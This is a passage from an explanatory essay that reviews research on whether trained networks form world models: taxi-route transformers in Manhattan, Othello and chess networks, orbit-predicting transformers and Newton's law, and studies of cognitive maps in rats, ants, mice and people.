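| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The drop at 1% is worse than it looks, because most of the valid routes probably contained no detour. The shortest-path routes average about 39 turns, and a route of that length has a 68% chance of containing no detour. Since 69% of the routes were valid, a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail. Its training data contained only efficient routes, so it had no examples of how to continue after a wrong turn.

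The random-walk network had plenty of such practice and handled far more interference. It completed 51% of its routes even when, 75% of the time, the researchers replaced its choice with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. Psychologists also use detours to test whether animals have cognitive maps, but the animal has usually been able to explore beyond the most efficient route.

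### The map implied by the directions

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's directions implied. They kept the real intersections in place and processed 6,400 generated routes. As long as a route was legal, their algorithm added real streets. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm added a false street, choosing the end point that would make the most of the route's later turns legal.

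The map from the network trained on random walks looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below.

A network with a perfect map could also produce some false streets by occasionally writing the wrong direction. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and put random errors into 20% of them, the same share that the network got wrong. The map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the network's was, so random errors can't explain the network's map.

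But the control does not cover a network with an accurate map of the streets and a wrong estimate of its position. Its next turns would fit the streets around some other intersection. Because the algorithm picks the end point that best fits the following turns, it could draw a false street to that intersection. The resulting map would look incoherent even though the network's own map was accurate.

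### A good map and a lost taxi

There is now evidence that this happened. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internal activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from every time the taxi was there to get a characteristic pattern. For 99.6% of intersections, this pattern let them identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time on new rides.

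They then tested whether the network used these patterns. In one experiment, the taxi was one move from its goal, and the researchers changed the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, also one move from the goal but in another direction. The network chose the right move for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted the pattern of a random intersection. The network also represented most of the connections between intersections. A probe correctly predicted where a legal move would lead from the network's activations 89.2% of the time, even at intersections left out of the probe's training data.

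The failures came mostly from how the network stores its position. It has to fit thousands of intersections into a limited space, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern of a wrong intersection can become stronger, and the network may output a move that is legal only there. Many of these mix-ups still produce legal moves because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns.

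The signal was especially weak when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up only 0.1% of all situations in ordinary rides. In the rides used to reconstruct the map, they made up 5.4% of situations but accounted for 57.4% of failures.

Beckmann and colleagues also looked at 94 pairs of routes that had failed the compression test. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activations after each route, so the problem arose in the long continuations that the test generates. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

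Part of this drop comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. The continuations to the furthest destinations had a median length of 85 moves, so 30 of them contain about 2,550 moves. If mismatches were independent, a network with one mismatch per 3,700 moves would fail about half of the pairs. So a low compression score can come from rare errors over many moves or from a badly wrong map.

This doesn't make the original result wrong. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by what a model produces, and a network that loses track of the correct position does not meet that definition. The explanation may also be incomplete, since strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69. But the random-walk network does have a world model in the sense that Li and colleagues use, because it has an internal state that researchers can read and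 that affects the output.

In the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. These low figures are consistent with the networks' poor coherence scores. However, the trained probes that Vafa and colleagues used were right over 90% of the time on the same networks, so the result depends heavily on how the networks' internals are read.

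### Is an unlikely move an illegal one?

The scores also depend on the threshold for accepting a move. These are the results for the random-walk network in a smaller set of tests:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the network accepts almost everything and starts to resemble the Connect-4 model. Vafa and colleagues note that no threshold gives a perfect result on every measure and conclude that all the networks are incoherent. The conclusion is convincing for the two networks trained on efficient routes, which do badly on distinction at every threshold, but less so for the random-walk network, which comes fairly close to coherence at a threshold of 0.0001.

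The threshold also counts a move as illegal under the model if the model gives it a low probability. A perfect planner trained on shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way. It would score badly on distinction recall, which requires the model to accept every legal continuation, however inefficient.

Noisy shortest paths cause a similar problem for the compression test. A taxi's earlier turns give clues about the traffic pattern, so even a perfect predictor might predict different continuations after two routes to the same corner. Karvonen's chess network similarly used earlier moves to estimate the players' skill. Random walks avoid this problem because the two routes in each pair have the same length, and where a random walk goes next does not depend on how it reached its current position. Any difference between the predicted continuations is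 therefore an error. The detour test also avoids the problem, because a network only has to continue legally. The networks trained on efficient routes failed that test too.

### What the training data changes

The Othello results follow the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues tested the two versions of Othello-GPT whose activations Li and colleagues had probed for the board position. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the version trained on random games completed 97% of its games without an illegal move, and the version trained on championship games completed 5%.

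Random games include legal but bad moves that good players avoid. A network trained only on good players' games has little chance to learn which of the moves it never sees are illegal and which are just bad. However, the two sets of Othello games also differed greatly in size.

The taxi networks provide better evidence that variety matters. The noisy-path and random-walk networks both had 1.5 billion parameters. The noisy-path network made five passes through its smaller data set and so processed more text in total, about 8.4 billion tokens compared with 4.7 billion. But it scored only 0.05 on compression, while the random-walk network scored 0.50.

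More training and a different objective also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained new networks on the random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance had not settled after one. An ordinary next-word predictor scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of its routes with detours at 75% of steps. Another network was trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move, which rewards it for keeping a compact summary of its situation that it can update with each move. It scored 0.71 and completed 95% of the routes.

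A third network, trained to predict several moves at once, had a compression score of only 0.32 but completed 87% of the routes, slightly more than the ordinary network. So a higher compression score doesn't always mean a network handles detours better. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that, for networks trained on shortest paths, predicting several moves at once improved both compression and performance with 1% detours.

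### Searching for a sequence that breaks the model

Balogh and Jelasity object that the threshold is arbitrary and that the method works only for finite automata. They test a simpler property, soundness. A model is sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence, so one counterexample shows that it is not. This test needs no threshold and works even when the rules are too complex for a finite automaton to express. Soundness is a weaker property than recovery, because a chess player who knew only a few legal moves for each position would be sound.

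To find counterexamples in chess, they wrote a program that plays White against the network. Its strongest version works as follows:

1. It lists all of White's legal moves.
2. For each one, it checks how much probability the network would give to its most likely illegal reply.
3. It plays the move for which this probability is highest.
4. It repeats this until the network makes an illegal choice or the game ends.

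None of the 24 networks was sound. One network, trained on 10 million random games, made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games. The program made it fail from 97.2% of 1,000 starting positions, compared with 17.2% when White played the network's own preferred moves. So the network's errors are rare in normal play, but an opponent who looks for them can find them easily.

In over half of the 97.2%, the network wrongly predicted that the game was over. The program got the network to produce an illegal move from 44.5% of the positions, which is still very high for a network that seems almost perfect by the usual measure.

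Networks trained on large sets of human games seemed much sounder at first. The program made one trained on 16 million games fail from only about 38% of positions, but the test games had all started with openings from the training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started with 30 random legal moves by each player instead, the failure rate rose to 86.4%. The network had looked sound partly because play stayed close to familiar games. This differs from the usual finding that random data is better, and shows that the result depends heavily on where the test begins.

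They also trained networks to predict all the legal moves instead of the one a player made, which teaches the rules more directly. A network trained this way on 10 million random games lasted 81 moves on average against the program, up from 52, but it still failed from 99.2% of positions. Many networks also became extremely unreliable when games went past the 150 moves allowed in training, although the rules for moving the pieces stay the same.

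### Seating puzzles for language models

Networks trained on a single game or city may not behave like general language models, so Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on logic puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements still possible. For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state because each leaves only the orders B, A, C and C, A, B. A coherent model should therefore accept the same further statements after either one.

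The researchers gave each model two sets of equivalent statements and asked whether a further statement was possible. The models could reason in writing before answering. If a model gave different answers for any of five further statements, it failed the pair. The table shows four of the models:

| Model | Solves the complete puzzle | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
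| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

According to the paper's text, no model scored above 40% on compression, but in its table Qwen 1.5 110B scored 0.53. The main finding holds whichever figure is correct, since every model was far from consistent.

GPT-4 scored 1.00 on puzzles with only one possible arrangement and 0.21 on the compression test, which often left several arrangements open. The compression test is also scored strictly. If GPT-4 judged each statement correctly 84% of the time and its errors were independent, its two answers about a further statement would match about 73% of the time, and all five pairs of answers would match only about 21% of the time. The score of 0.21 is therefore compatible with fairly good judgement of individual statements. The mismatches are still real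 inconsistencies, because both questions in each pair had the same answer for the same reason.

Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real-world use, scientists warn* mixed these experiments up. It mentions GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and then reports that language models gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York while relying on maps full of non-existent streets. Those directions came from the networks that Vafa and colleagues had trained on routes alone. The researchers tested GPT-4 only on the seating puzzles and did not test Claude.

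Live Science also quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets reduces accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The 67% figure is close to the shortest-path network's result, but the random-walk network still completed 99% of its routes when detours occurred at 1% of steps.

### Current models

No published study appears to have applied the compression and distinction measures to a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is *Grid-Bench* (2026), in which a model has to give the complete state of a simple world after a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64 events.

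Small errors could easily cause this steep decline. If each event carried a 5% risk of a permanent mistake, only about 4% of answers would be right after 64 events, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than that. All six models in *Grid-Bench* sometimes gave the right state at a later point in a history after getting an earlier point wrong. *Grid-Bench* asked about each point separately, so an error in one answer did not have to carry over to the next. Later events may also have overwritten the part the model got wrong.

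*Grid-Bench* measures whether a model can follow one history accurately, but doesn't compare two histories that lead to the same state. The seating puzzles would make that comparison easy, because they require only prompts. Three people can sit in three seats in six ways, so a reasoning model could list all six and check each statement against them. It would probably score far higher than GPT-4 did, at least until the puzzles had too many arrangements to write down.

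## Predicting orbits without learning the law of gravity

The coherence tests check a network on the task it was trained for. A world model should also help with new tasks in the same world, and the history of astronomy has a well-known example. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but they did not explain why planets move this way or help with other problems. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from general laws of motion and a law of gravity:

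$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

Suppose a planet's distance from its star varies between 1 and 2 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the sun), and the gravitational force on it at the closest point is 8 units. At the furthest point, the masses are the same and the distance has doubled, so the law of gravity gives a force of 8/2² = 2 units. Someone who had only fitted an ellipse to the orbit could predict when the planet will be 2 AU away, but not whether the force there will be 2, 4 or 8 units.

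*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. Keyon Vafa also led the Manhattan study.

### How the inductive bias probe works

Many rules can fit a small set of examples, and the one a learner picks reveals its inductive bias. A network that has learned how a world works should favour rules that depend on the state of that world. Vafa and colleagues test this with an "inductive bias probe":

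1. They propose a world model, which specifies the possible states and the state that each input leads to.
2. They generate many small data sets for new tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the trained network on each data set, meaning that they briefly train it further.
4. They collect each copy's answers to inputs that were not in its data.
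5. They check whether the copies treat inputs alike when the states are the same and differently when the states differ.

For example, suppose a piece starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay (S). The histories RRL and RS both end at position 2. A new task might give each position a random label, 0 or 1. If position 2 is missing from the fine-tuning data, either label is acceptable, so the researchers do not score accuracy. But a copy that labels RRL as 1 should also label RS as 1.

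Two scores summarise the results. Let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the answer to input *x* from the copy fine-tuned on data set *D*, and φ(*x*) the state that *x* leads to. Then

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the copies treat inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether they treat inputs with different states differently. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network has to do well on both, as with compression and distinction.

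Orbits involve continuous quantities, so requiring exact matches would be too strict. The researchers instead measure the average distance between the copies' predictions for two inputs. They compare this with an "oracle", a simple predictor that knows the true state.

### Accurate orbits and poor forces

The training data consisted of 10 million simulated sequences, about 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the positions of one to ten planets around a star, at intervals of either a week or six months. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bins. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.

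The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from predicting that the planets would not move.

The model did badly on the inductive bias probe. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of it, each on 100 examples of a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

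Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data. Its other predictions were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. They did this for five random samples of the predictions:

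| Sample | Best formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

When the researchers applied the same procedure to the oracle, it recovered the true law from all five samples.

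Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas don't support this. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same set of test systems, so the network had no way to switch laws between them. The formulas also make little sense as laws. If $m_1$ is in solar masses, the second formula gives practically the same force for every planet, because the simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the sun's mass. Symbolic regression always returns some formula and can easily return a different one each time if the predictions are mostly noise. The result does show that the network predicted forces badly.

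The difficulty of inferring a planet's mass from its orbit does not seem to explain the network's failure. A light planet and a heavy one do follow nearly the same path, but the researchers gave the network two known forces from each test system. As in the example with 8 units, it only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better.

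### Tests on general language models

General language models have read about Newton's law, so their difficulty would be recognising when to use it. Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five simulated solar systems. For each system, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values without saying that these were forces. Most predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover the true law from them.

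The models could have tested an inverse-square law on the numbers in the published example prompt. At the point (−26.06, −7.01), the value is about 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, and the squared distance from the sun is about 728. At the last point, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657. If the value follows an inverse-square law, it should rise to 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728/657, or about 3.22 × 10⁻⁵. A solver could check this guess against the other known values.

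This test is much weaker evidence than the main experiment because it covered only five systems, without fine-tuning. The models had to guess what the numbers meant and then write out 450 values. These models date from the first half of 2025. A newer model that writes and runs programs, as GPT-6 Astra did in unfamiliar games, could test an inverse-square formula much more easily.

### Lines, Othello and legal moves

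Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the line of positions and to Othello. They compared transformers with four other types of network that process sequences one step at a time and carry forward an internal state. These are some of the scores after training on next-move prediction:

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
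| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the networks almost always chose legal moves. On the line, they did well with two or three positions and worse as the number of positions grew. The transformers consistently did worse than the other networks.

In Othello, the networks seemed to group boards by their legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board still allowed the same moves as the real one. Next-move training rewards this grouping because a network can ignore any difference between two boards that doesn't affect which moves are legal.

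Earlier studies decoded almost the whole board from the internal states of Othello networks. The two results are compatible, since a network may encode the full board but rely more on the legal moves when it learns something new from 100 examples.

### Do probe scores predict performance on new tasks?

To test whether the scores matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three new tasks: saying which colour had more discs on the board, whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black had more discs along the edges. They then compared accuracy with the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which is high when a network does well on both scores. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 and conclude that networks with better scores do better on new tasks.

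However, they give these correlations without a sign, and their published scores imply that all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. An untrained RNN, an older type of network, had by far the highest ratio, about 23, because it almost always distinguished different boards. It was also the least accurate on the edge task, at 82%. The trained transformer had a ratio of only 1.9 and got 99.6% right. The RNN accounts for much of the edge-task correlation's size, but the correlation stays negative without it. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that good probe scores predict good performance.

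Every network trained to predict the next move did better on all three tasks than the same type of network without that training. The transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs, for instance, rose from 75% to 96%. The networks had evidently learned something about the board that carried over to new tasks, even though their probe scores were unimpressive.

### From ellipses to forces

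Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure to learn Newton's law on three design choices.

The original orbit network divides space into bins and starts with a random list of numbers for each one. Neighbouring bins are therefore initially as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates off the lists it had learned, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters.

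They studied this problem in small networks trained on sine waves. With *D* training tokens and *V* bins, the error in the learned map was roughly

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

so a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Using continuous coordinates avoids the problem.

But small errors compound quickly when a network predicts continuous coordinates, and the simulated planet may crash into the sun or fly off into space. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which trained the network to recover from small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous prediction was more accurate than prediction with bins for every amount of data they tried.

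Even then, the network did not become Newtonian until they shortened its context, the stretch of history it can use, to two positions. Two are enough in principle because

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

where **r** is the position, **a** the acceleration due to gravity and Δ*t* the time between positions. The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the star. Take a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where gravity at that distance is also 1, with Δ*t* = 0.2. If it was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity shifts this by −0.04 horizontally, to (0.9799, 0.1987), which is almost exactly right.

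Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity inside the networks:

| Context | Force (R²) | Shape and orientation of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the short context represented the force almost perfectly, while the one with the long context represented the ellipse. Long contexts also gave better predictions, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Training a network only to predict positions therefore favors a Keplerian solution.

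This experiment was much simpler than the original. Each orbit had one planet and 100 positions, and the star's mass was the same in every system. The force per unit of mass therefore depended only on the planet's distance from the star, and the network never had to learn how the star's mass affects the force. If stars differed in mass, the network would need at least three positions, rather than two, to determine how strongly the star pulls.

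The original data also made forces hard to detect. At Earth's distance from the sun, gravity shifts a planet in one weekly step about 0.0145 AU from where a straight line would take it, which is about the width of one bin. At 10 AU, the shift is a hundredth of a bin. The original network therefore usually had to combine many positions in the weekly sequences to detect any force.

### Did fine-tuning erase the forces?

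The probe itself may be partly to blame. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of extracting the force. These are the correlations with the true force in 50 sets of test systems from outside the training range:

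| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the network's activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Much of the information about forces was therefore in the network before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers and made the planets' speed and distance harder to read from them. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every system had a star of the same mass. That criticism applies to the original test on our solar system, but not to the test that produced the five strange formulas, because that test used thousands of systems with different stars.

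That larger test had another weakness. Fine-tuning minimised the squared error, and the strongest forces across the test's systems could be more than a billion times the weakest. A few heavy planets close to their stars would have dominated the training, and errors on the others would have had little effect. The oracle did not have this problem because it averaged the values of similar known cases.

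Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to predict a simulated supernova accurately. Linear probes found little information about the gas's internal energy, with a correlation of at most 0.21, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The improvement apparently came from learning the new task from the fine-tuning data.

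Despite the correlation of 0.91, the formula that Internò and colleagues derived from their probe differs from Newton's law. It contains a 1/*r*² term, but also an extra term that depends on distance and the star's mass. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the force information inside the network changes its predictions, so the network may not use that information. What the inductive bias probe measures also matters in practice, because developers often adapt networks by fine-tuning them, and a network that loses its information about forces during fine-tuning can't apply it to the new task.

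These experiments are poor evidence of a limit on transformers, because the same type of network represented forces almost perfectly when it had a different input format and a shorter context. IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, also describes transformers trained on a simple oscillator that internally computed the matrix exponential, a standard way to calculate how such a system changes over time. The training setup seems a better explanation, because it rewarded accurate positions, which a Keplerian network can predict very well. However, Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their short-context network, so it is still unclear whether representing forces would help it learn a new task.

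## Comparing model representations with those of people and animals

Researchers who infer from these failures that language models lack robust world models also claim that people and animals have them. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from studies of navigation, where researchers have argued for decades about what a rat, an ant or a person needs to represent to find the way. That debate affects the comparison, because language models can't fall short of people and animals in an ability that people and animals don't have.

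### Rats in Tolman's mazes

In the early 20th century, many psychologists thought that animals learn only from rewards. The American psychologist Edward Tolman tested this idea in a 1930 experiment. One group of rats wandered through a maze without food for ten days, while another group found food at the end every day. When the first group began to find food on the eleventh day, it made as few wrong turns as the other group within about a day. The rats had evidently learned the layout during the unrewarded days, an effect psychologists call latent learning.

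In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues tested whether rats could use such knowledge to find a shortcut. The rats first learned a roundabout path to food. The researchers then blocked that path and opened new ones that fanned out from the start like the rays of the sun. Many rats chose the path that led most directly to the food, and Tolman took this as evidence of a cognitive map. (Historians disagree about what he meant by the term. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that readers have projected later psychology onto it.)

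The shortcut result has rarely been replicated. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed a dozen replications with rats, squirrel monkeys and people. Only 17% of the experiments showed shortcutting. In 32%, subjects favoured paths next to the one they had trained on, and in 26% they had no preference.

Tolman's rats may have headed for a light that was above the food during both training and testing. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, removed such cues from a virtual copy of the maze, and their human participants did not choose the most direct corridor. *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies* describes three more experiments in a virtual copy, in which people either followed the route they had learned or headed for the light.

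These results don't prove that rats and people lack maps. An animal with an excellent map might still prefer a path beside the one that has always led to food. Similarly, a mathematician can know logic and still fail Wason's card problem. By the same reasoning, falling back on a familiar procedure doesn't prove that a language model lacks a world model.

### What a shortcut can prove

Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, listed three simpler explanations that researchers must rule out before they credit an animal with a map because it took a shortcut:

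1. The animal may have taken the shortcut before.
2. It may have kept track of how far it had gone in each direction and worked out the way back from that.
3. It may have recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle and walked towards it.

In one study, an experimenter carried chimpanzees around a familiar enclosure while someone hid food. The chimpanzees later took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the experimenter's path. This shows that they remembered the places well, but they could have headed for familiar landmarks and looked for the food from there. A 1986 report of shortcuts in honeybees had a similar problem, as other groups either failed to repeat the result or succeeded only when the bees could see prominent landmarks near the goal.

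Bennett found no study of any species, including humans, that had ruled out all three explanations, and he recommended abandoning the term "cognitive map". His position was extreme even then. Sherry's *Middle-Scale Navigation* (1996) introduced papers that ranged from Bennett's rejection of the term to new proposals for how the brain implements cognitive maps.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Tolman, and later the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, thought of a cognitive map as a memory of landmarks that lets an animal take new shortcuts. Randy Gallistel, whom Marcus follows in his argument about ants, uses the term for any representation of space in the brain that an animal uses to plan its movements. By this definition every animal has a cognitive map, and as Bennett points out, even following a fixed series of landmarks would count as using one.

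This makes it easy to apply different standards to animals and networks without noticing. By a standard as broad as Gallistel's, Othello-GPT has a model of its board, because it keeps a record of the position and uses it to choose moves. Bennett would have said in 1996 that nobody had demonstrated a cognitive map by the strict standard, even in people. Marcus's contrast depends on a standard that ants meet and language models don't. He could reasonably point to the ant's persistent record of its location, but that difference is narrower than one having a world model and the other lacking one.

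### How an ant gets home

A desert ant follows a winding path in search of food and then runs straight back to its nest. It does this by path integration, the second of Bennett's simpler explanations. If the ant has walked distances $d_i$ in directions $\theta_i$, the way home is

$$\mathbf{h} = -\sum_i d_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)$$

An ant that has gone 30 m east and 40 m north from its nest has to go 30 m west and 40 m south to return, which is a straight run of 50 m. It needs to store only a running total of how far it has gone in each direction, no matter how complicated its path was. If an experimenter moves the ant just before it heads home, it runs about the same distance in the same direction and misses the nest.

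Path integration is flexible, because it brings the ant home from places it has never visited before, by a route it has never taken. It is also coherent, because any two paths to the same place add up to the same total. But the ant needs no record of what lies between it and the nest. Flexible behaviour in a new place can therefore come from a very small model, and observers can easily credit an animal with a larger model than it has.

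Errors build up during path integration. An ant whose heading is off by 5° misses its nest by about 4.4 m after walking 50 m. Bennett notes that animals in real environments therefore also need some memory of landmarks. The networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes had no equivalent of landmarks, because nothing in their input confirmed where they were. The random-walk network got lost late in long routes for a different reason than an ant would, but losing track of position is a normal hazard of navigating this way.

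People may rely on similar methods more than they realise. In *Human spatial representation*, Wang and Spelke (2002) argue that people and other animals navigate mostly with temporary representations centred on the traveller. In their view, researchers have assumed that people carry lasting maps in their heads because people use paper maps.

### Human maps that cannot be drawn

If people had an accurate mental map, its distances and directions would be consistent with each other. In 2017, the psychologist William Warren and colleagues tested this with a virtual maze that people explored on foot. In one version, two hidden "wormholes" seamlessly moved people to another part of the maze and turned them by 90°. No flat map can show this maze consistently, because a place's position depends on the route taken to it.

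People learned to find their way around the maze anyway. When they had to walk directly towards an object they couldn't see, they tended to head for where the wormholes made it seem to be, even when this contradicted the rest of the layout. Warren and colleagues concluded that people store something like a graph, in which places are points and the connections between them include rough distances and turns. Each connection can be useful even if they don't all fit on one map.

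Judging by this result, a traveller can navigate well with knowledge that doesn't fit on a flat map. The map of Manhattan that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from a model, with its impossible streets and imaginary flyovers, is therefore weak evidence that the model represents space in an inhuman way.

But the two kinds of inconsistency have different sources. The wormhole maze itself was inconsistent, and people's shortcuts reflected their experience of it. Manhattan's streets do fit on a map, but the taxi networks' routes included turns that do not exist. A graph of places also lets a traveller reroute when a connection is closed, whereas the network trained on shortest paths usually failed after a single detour. The lack of a single flat map is therefore not a reason to think that the networks differ from people, but the invented streets and failed detours still are.

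### Mice that reuse the structure of a task

Experiments on mice test more directly whether animals carry a principle over to new content. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained 13 mice on a grid of nine locations. Water became available at four of these in a repeating order (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, then *a* again). In each new task, the four locations changed but the four-step loop stayed the same.

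The researchers looked at the first trial of a new task, when a mouse had just found the water at *d*. It had never travelled from *d* to *a* in this task, so it could not remember that *a* came next, but it could infer this if it knew about the loop. Experienced mice took the most direct path back to *a* more often than expected by chance, and more often than they returned there too early from *b* or *c*. The researchers checked that the mice's habits in the maze and the distances between locations did not explain this.

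The mice could not do this at first. They averaged 335 trials on each of their first ten tasks, or about 3,350 in all, before moving to a faster schedule of three new tasks a day. After learning the loop of four locations, some mice quickly learned a loop of five.

In *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Samborska, Butler and colleagues, 2022), nine mice poked their noses into one port to start a trial and then chose between two others, one of which was more likely to give a reward. Once a mouse chose the better port 75% of the time, the researchers switched the probabilities. After ten switches, they used different ports for the start and both choices. Over ten such layouts, the mice got faster at noticing a switch. They also got faster at learning the new sequence of pokes, which took many switches in early layouts but only one by the end.

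In both experiments, the surface form changed and the underlying structure stayed the same, much as in Mystery Blocksworld. The experiments are good evidence that mice can learn a structure and apply it elsewhere, but weaker evidence of an advantage over language models, because the mice first practised many versions of the same problem. A language model that learned base-9 addition from 16 examples was arguably doing something similar. The larger difference is in the amount of prior experience. The mice needed thousands of trials, while language models learn from enormous amounts of text, though evolution had already adapted the mouse brain to finding food and water.

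### Keeping structure apart from content

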